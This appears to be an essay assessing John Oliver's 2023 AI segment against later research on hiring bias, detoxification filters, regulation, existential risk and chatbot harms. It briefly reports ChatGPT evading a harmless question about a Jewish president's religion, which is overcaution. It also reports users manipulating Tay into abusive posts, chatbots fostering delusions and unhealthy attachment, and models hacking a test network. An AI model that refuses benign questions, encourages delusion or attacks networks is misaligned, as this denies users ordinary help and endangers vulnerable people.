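The companies that sell these tools say that software reduces human bias, a reply Oliver covered in one sentence. They have a point, because a biased tool could still be less biased than human recruiters. For a 2022 study, Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers, and applicants with distinctively Black names were about 2 percentage points less likely to hear back.

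Audits of language models are inconclusive. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés. Women got higher scores than men with similar qualifications, while Black men got lower scores than white men. The differences amounted to roughly 1 to 3 percentage points in the chance of being hired, about as large as the human bias in Kline's study, although the two studies measured different things.

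Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found that models favoured Black and female candidates once the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture. The gap in interview rates reached 12%. Oliver's examples would lead a viewer to expect roughly the reverse, but this is still algorithmic bias. The finding also means a tool could pass an audit with one prompt and fail with another.

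Having a person make the final decision may not help much. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between candidates using AI recommendations. When the recommendations were severely biased by race, people followed them up to about 90% of the time.

### Tay, and what filters remove

Oliver then said that ChatGPT's training data is the internet, which "can be a cesspool". His example of what could happen was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after it started praising Hitler. But Tay wasn't quite a case of biased training data, because users deliberately fed it abuse and got some of its worst tweets by telling it to repeat what they said. ChatGPT didn't change after each conversation in this way, so its users couldn't quickly corrupt it for everyone else.

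His point about overcorrection was better supported. Someone had asked ChatGPT what religion the first Jewish president of the United States would be, and it answered that this was impossible to predict and that the focus should be on qualifications. Oliver then cited a study which found that filtering out toxic speech can reduce a system's coverage of "texts about, and dialects of, marginalized groups". That phrase appears word for word in the abstract of *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a 2021 DeepMind paper by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues. They tested their own model, which had 1.4 billion parameters and was much smaller than ChatGPT, released more than a year later.

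One of their methods was to clean the training data. A separate program scored each document from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be toxic, and the researchers removed every document above a chosen score and trained the model on the rest. The strictest version kept only 22% of the documents. This lowered the model's chance of producing at least one toxic passage in 25 unprompted attempts from 16% to 4%.

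The problem came from the scoring program, which gave a score above 0.5 to 27.9% of tweets in African-American English but only 15.4% of tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English. A filter that relies on these scores will therefore tend to remove more of the African-American English, which made up just 0.07% of the documents before filtering. The model was already worse at predicting tweets in that dialect, and filtering widened the gap. Before filtering, its average loss, a measure of prediction error, was 5.53 for African-American English tweets and 4.77 for White-aligned ones, which means it gave each correct next piece of text roughly half the probability in the African-American English tweets.

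*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) explains why a scoring program makes this mistake. The program learns from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, and labellers who don't know African-American English sometimes take it for rudeness. Abusive comments also often name the group they attack, so the program learns to treat words like "gay" and "Muslim" as signs of abuse, just as the skin-cancer detector learned to treat rulers as signs of cancer.

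Xu and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One method of detoxifying the model multiplied its perplexity, another measure of prediction error, by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. They also mention Zo, a later Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

Oliver's punchline was that filters solve racism by "simply erasing minorities". That overstates the results, because the filtered models got worse at nearly all text, though more so at text by and about minorities. Welbl and colleagues also thought that less biased scoring programs might avoid the trade-off. ChatGPT may have avoided the question about the Jewish president because OpenAI had trained it partly on people's ratings of its answers. If raters had marked it down for guessing at anyone's religion, it might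 have learned to avoid similar questions, even one that contained its own answer. This is only a guess, but a filter on the training data seems a less likely cause.

### Can anyone prove it?

In discussing remedies, Oliver played a clip of an attorney who thought that a lot of AI hiring technology was illegal but that, at least under existing American law, "you just can't prove it". That law already forbids some hiring practices that shut out a protected group without a good job-related reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate. But rejected applicants usually don't know whether a program scored their application, let alone how it scored everyone else's.

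Oliver didn't mention that New York City had already passed a law on bias in automated hiring tools in 2021. Since July 2023, employers there who use certain tools of this kind have had to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool picks 30% of women and 40% of men, the result for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no pass mark. The required audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could reject everyone over fifty and still show no bias in the results.

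The law has had little effect so far. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, and the law gives employers a lot of discretion to decide that it doesn't apply to them. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

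The attorney's claim is also being tested in court. Five days before the segment aired, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. He said he had applied for more than a hundred jobs through it and been rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

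In July 2024 a federal judge let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was acting as an agent of the employers, which could make a software company, as well as its customers, liable for discrimination. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged forty and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software was biased, but a lawsuit that gets this far can force a company to hand over evidence that no applicant could otherwise get.

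### What became of the European rules

Oliver called the European Union's plan "a good start". It sorted uses of AI by risk and set strict obligations for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The EU adopted the plan in 2024 as the AI Act, which bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring. Developers of high-risk systems must use relevant and sufficiently representative training data, and must check the data for bias.

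This deals fairly directly with pale male data. It may do less about bias in past decisions, because a complete and accurate record of whom a company hired can still reflect prejudice. Most developers of hiring software can also assess their own compliance, although regulators can investigate and fine them. The attorney in Oliver's clip had asked why on earth anyone would trust companies to regulate themselves. Self-driving cars, his other main example, mostly come under separate vehicle rules.

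The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force a few days earlier and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The duties for hiring software now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2028.

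## Immediate dangers before an AI apocalypse, and how television comedy has treated both

Oliver spent about two sentences on an AI apocalypse. He said some people had "already jumped to worrying" about one and were asking whether robots would destroy us all, but there were "more immediate dangers", and opportunities, "that we really need to start talking about". Biased hiring tools were among those dangers. He didn't say that a catastrophe was impossible or that people who feared one were silly.

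Oliver gave his reasons later in the segment. He said that all the AI in use was narrow and that general AI was probably at least a decade away, if it ever came. Meanwhile, companies were already using AI to rank job applicants and steer cars, and it was failing in ways that nobody expected. He argued that the problem "right now" was that AI was stupid, not that it was smart, so people should start with the harm it was already doing. He limited this argument to the AI of early 2023 by saying "right now" and by adding "yet" after saying that AI wasn't self-aware.

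The argument also depends on a premise Oliver never stated, that the two worries compete. If people can worry about a catastrophe without neglecting biased hiring tools, the fact that those tools are already here is no reason to postpone discussing the catastrophe. The two worries compete for time on a half-hour programme, but it is less clear that they compete for viewers' concern or government money.

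Near the end of the segment, Oliver warned that unintended consequences "can be hard to anticipate", and said that nobody expected Facebook to contribute to genocide when it launched. That is a good reason to think about disasters that haven't happened yet, and it counts against his earlier decision to set aside the biggest one, an AI apocalypse.

The segment aired three months before a public statement made extinction from AI a mainstream subject. In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The worry was older. In a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2018, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out as badly as human extinction.

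### Was ChatGPT narrow?

Oliver put ChatGPT in the same category as the program that played Breakout. In one sense ChatGPT does have a single task, predicting text, but people have written about nearly everything, so a program that predicts text well can attempt a huge range of tasks. In the weeks before the segment, researchers reported that ChatGPT had scored at or near the pass mark on the American medical licensing exams, and four law professors in Minnesota found that it would have passed their courses with a C+ average, though nobody had trained it specifically for either.

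Bing's chatbot fits the category even less well, because it was already running on GPT-4. Less than a month after the segment, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft said in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of general AI. The researchers weren't neutral, because Microsoft had a stake in OpenAI, but they did test the model on mathematics, coding, medicine and law.

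Oliver's two categories combine how many things a system can do with how well it does them. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated these in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They classed AlphaFold, the protein program Oliver praised, as narrow but superhuman. They classed ChatGPT as general, but only at the lowest level, about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. This describes the ChatGPT of 2023 much better than "narrow" does, because it fell short of J.A.R.V.I.S. mainly in skill rather than range.

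AI systems have since gained the skill too. In "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date" (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Even so, it no longer makes sense to call systems like these "stupid", and they are general AI by Oliver's own definition.

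The second half of his line, "in ways we can't always predict", has held up better, since capable systems still make strange mistakes. Oliver linked present dangers to AI's stupidity and distant ones to its intelligence. That distinction no longer holds, because hacking is an immediate danger that comes from AI being smart. Anyone who still wants to put immediate harms first needs a different reason.

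### Better reasons for putting present harms first

Within months of the segment, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender wrote an essay for *Scientific American*, "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". They pointed to wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, which already had victims. They also thought that talk of all-powerful machines suited the companies building them. *Nature* made a similar case in an editorial that June, saying that this image of AI encouraged investment and weakened arguments for regulation. It called stories about existential risk "fearmongering".

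These arguments don't depend on AI being stupid. When a tool has already harmed people, investigators can find out what happened and lawmakers can write a rule against it. It is much harder to write a good rule about a machine that doesn't exist, or to tell whether the rule is working. The point about companies' motives is weaker, because a warning that is convenient for a company can still be true.

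The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), accused *Nature* of ignoring a basic rule of safety, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real risk was about one in 100.

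Price wants a much stricter limit for AI because it could kill eight billion people rather than seven people. He uses commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper bound on the risk we should accept. That limit makes dismissing the danger very hard to justify, since even a one in 1,000 chance of AI killing everyone would mean an expected loss of eight million lives.

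One objection is that this rule would let anyone stop any project by inventing a horrible enough story. Price concedes that the objection is reasonable in general, but replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The 5% in Grace's survey is an example, though it is a guess rather than a measured rate. Price also asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since the same regulators will have to deal with them.

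Price's argument is a stronger criticism of *Nature* than of Oliver, who postponed the subject without sneering at it. The argument also doesn't cover how a comedian should divide 28 minutes. But Oliver gave only two sentences to a risk that many experts took seriously, and he could have added a third explaining why they did.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Joy Buolamwini, whose work Oliver featured, argued in October 2023 that playing up hypothetical existential harms draws money and lawmakers' attention away from existing ones. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis. The best test of it so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich.

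They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Everyone then rated various risks. The table gives the difference between people who read the headlines about the threat to humanity and the control group.

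| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, as one would expect. If the distraction hypothesis were right, the numbers in the other three rows should be negative, but only one is, the −0.42 from the second experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they corrected for the striking results that so many tests will produce by chance. After the correction, the −0.42 narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment didn't repeat it. Of the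 positive numbers, only the two in the top row and the +0.18 clearly met that standard.

In the third experiment, people also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, so the public apparently already shared Oliver's priorities.

However, Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions after people had read a few headlines. Buolamwini was concerned with what governments do, where foundations send money, and what editors leave out to make room for a story about extinction, none of which the study measured.

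*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides some evidence about editors' choices. It examines 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks came up in 7.2% of them, discrimination and bias in 13.0%, and economic risks such as job losses in 25.3%. A language model did most of the sorting and made a fair number of mistakes, but its results would have to be wildly wrong for extinction to have crowded out everything else. However, counting articles gives a front-page story and a short item equal weight.

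The evidence on policy and money is patchier. President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as more catastrophic dangers. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million, more than twice its previous grant. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November were on subjects related to existential risk. This evidence is inconclusive because nobody knows what governments and foundations would have done if the extinction statement had never appeared.

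Some people who fear extinction now put immediate harms first, as Oliver did, for tactical reasons. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages would get Americans to sign a petition or contact a representative. They showed 1,063 people sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The researchers concluded that public anger about everyday harms could lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. But they are campaigners, and choosing a message in a survey doesn't show that someone would contact a politician.

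### Slop and chatbots

Oliver has kept to immediate harms since 2023. In that year's segment he said experts feared that AI would soon "turbocharge the spread of abuse or misinformation online", and his main story in June 2025 was about the result, AI slop, which FlowingData's *ai slop on last week tonight* (2025) describes as "the fake generated stuff filling our feeds". Much of it is merely silly, but Oliver also showed fake pictures of disasters and worried that people would start to dismiss real pictures as fake. He ended by paying a chainsaw sculptor, whose work AI pages had copied, to carve a real version of an AI image.

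Oliver's main story on 26 April 2026, about chatbots, was much angrier. He argued that companies had "rushed" them to market "with very little consideration for the consequences", as The A.V. Club's *John Oliver unloads on the companies peddling AI chatbots* reported. One chatbot had convinced a man that he had invented a new form of mathematics. Several teenagers had died by suicide after becoming attached to chatbots, and the company Character.AI was facing multiple lawsuits.

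In *John Oliver Just Took the AI Industry Behind a Shed*, Landymore describes the clips Oliver used against the industry. Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, had said in 2023 that AI friends were ready for an explosion "right now", not in five years "when we solve all the problems". Altman predicted that people would form "very problematic" relationships with AI, but thought society would work out how to limit the damage. Oliver replied that Altman had made "a dangerous suicide bot" and left everyone else to make it safe. He said that ideally we would go back to 1990 and throw these companies into a volcano.

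In 2023, Oliver treated the Bing chatbot's messages to Kevin Roose as an example of the black box problem, and didn't ask how such messages might affect someone lonelier than Roose. Three years later, that was his main subject. The danger was already immediate in 2023, and the messages to Roose were a good example of it.

Jess Miers, who teaches law at the University of Akron, wrote the most detailed criticism of the chatbot episode. In *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, an article for the technology site Techdirt, Miers (2026) argued that Oliver had reduced suicide to a single cause. She wrote that the users in the current lawsuits had shown warning signs before they used a chatbot, and that Oliver didn't ask why other people had missed them. He cited a study in which one in eight young people had turned to chatbots for mental health support, but left out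 that over 90% of those users found it helpful. He also didn't mention that newer models are better at recognising when someone is suicidal.

Those are serious omissions. But a product can help most of its users and still do terrible harm to a few, and people who died couldn't answer a survey about whether it had helped. Doctors who spoke to Military.com for *John Oliver Raises Alarm on AI Chatbots as Experts Warn of Risks* (2026) were closer to Oliver's view. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard, said chatbots are "not ready to deliver care".

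Oliver was on Price's side in this argument, apparently without noticing. He wanted companies to guard against a rare and terrible outcome even though most conversations go well, and he compared chatbots to the earliest days of aviation, when people were more enthusiastic than careful. The same reasoning applies to extinction, where far more lives are at stake and the evidence about the probability is much weaker.

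Miers also objected to Oliver's remedy. Oliver had said that when companies promise to make their chatbots safer, they tacitly admit that the products weren't ready for release. Miers replied that this condemns companies whether or not they act. But Oliver was criticizing the original decision to release the chatbots, which later repairs don't excuse. Still, Miers had good reason to worry that if courts hold companies liable whenever a suicidal user comes to harm, the cheapest response would be to stop chatbots from discussing suicide at all. Some people would then lose the only place where they feel able to talk about it.

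### Catastrophe on *The Daily Show*

Other comedians have moved closer to the subject of an AI apocalypse, most clearly on *The Daily Show*, where Oliver was a correspondent before he joined HBO. In April 2024 its host, Jon Stewart, did a long item on the false promises of AI, and his main worry was jobs. By the autumn of 2026 the programme was joking about much worse dangers.

On 30 September, *The Daily Show* mocked a White House summit at which President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies had reached a "morally binding" agreement. *'The Daily Show' Takes Down Trump's 'Morally Binding' Agreement With AI CEOs* (Welch, 2026) reports the show's verdict as, more or less, that we are all doomed. A few days later, Jon Stewart offered an explanation of why Trump wasn't stopping "the AI apocalypse", as *Jon Stewart Exposes Donald Trump’s Potentially World-Ending Grift* (Boyle, 2026)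 calls it. At the end of November, Stewart asked the billionaires behind AI whether they expected everyone to accept "this precarious civilizational Jenga", according to *Jon Stewart attempts to get to the bottom of the NVIDIA scandal* (The A.V. Club, 2026).

Viewers have used these items for political purposes. In *Maybe we don’t need A.I. after all*, BetoMedia (2026) shared a clip from the 16 November programme and added its own demand for regulation "NOW".

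Although Stewart and Oliver emphasise different disasters, they distrust the same people. The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart confronts AI's cuddly little avatar of destruction* (2026) presents the October item as an attack on the "myth of self-regulated AI". Oliver had made the same attack in 2023, through the attorney in his clip about hiring software.

The summit may also have made catastrophe easier to joke about. In February 2023 an AI apocalypse was an abstract idea that brought films to mind. By October 2026 satirists had much better material in a president, a room full of executives and an unenforceable promise.

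### Does any of this change minds?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether the 2023 segment changed what viewers thought about AI. The nearest evidence concerns a much shorter item from May 2014, in which Oliver staged a "statistically representative" climate debate between 97 scientists and three sceptics. Brewer and McKnight, in *A Statistically Representative Climate Change Debate* (2017), randomly assigned 288 people to watch either that item or an Oliver video about net neutrality.

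Afterwards, people who had watched the climate item scored 6.21 out of 7 for believing that most scientists accept global warming, compared with 5.63 for the others. Their own belief in global warming was also higher, at 5.97 compared with 5.64. The effect on beliefs about scientists was largest among people with little interest in the environment and did not appear to depend on which party they supported.

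The result for people's own beliefs is shaky. Brewer and McKnight asked the people who saw the climate item what Oliver thought about global warming, and dropped the 15 who got it wrong. Those 15 believed in global warming less than the rest of their group, so dropping them raised its average, and the other group faced no such check. With them included, the difference was not statistically significant. The result for beliefs about scientists held with or without them. But the participants were young, with a median age of 21, and because they answered straight after watching, the effect might have faded within a week.

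The AI segment would probably be less persuasive than the climate item. The climate item filled a stage with people in lab coats to make one point, that nearly all the experts agree. The AI segment made a dozen points in 28 minutes, and Oliver told viewers that the experts disagree about general AI. If the public was already more worried about immediate harms than about extinction, he also had fewer minds to change about his main message.
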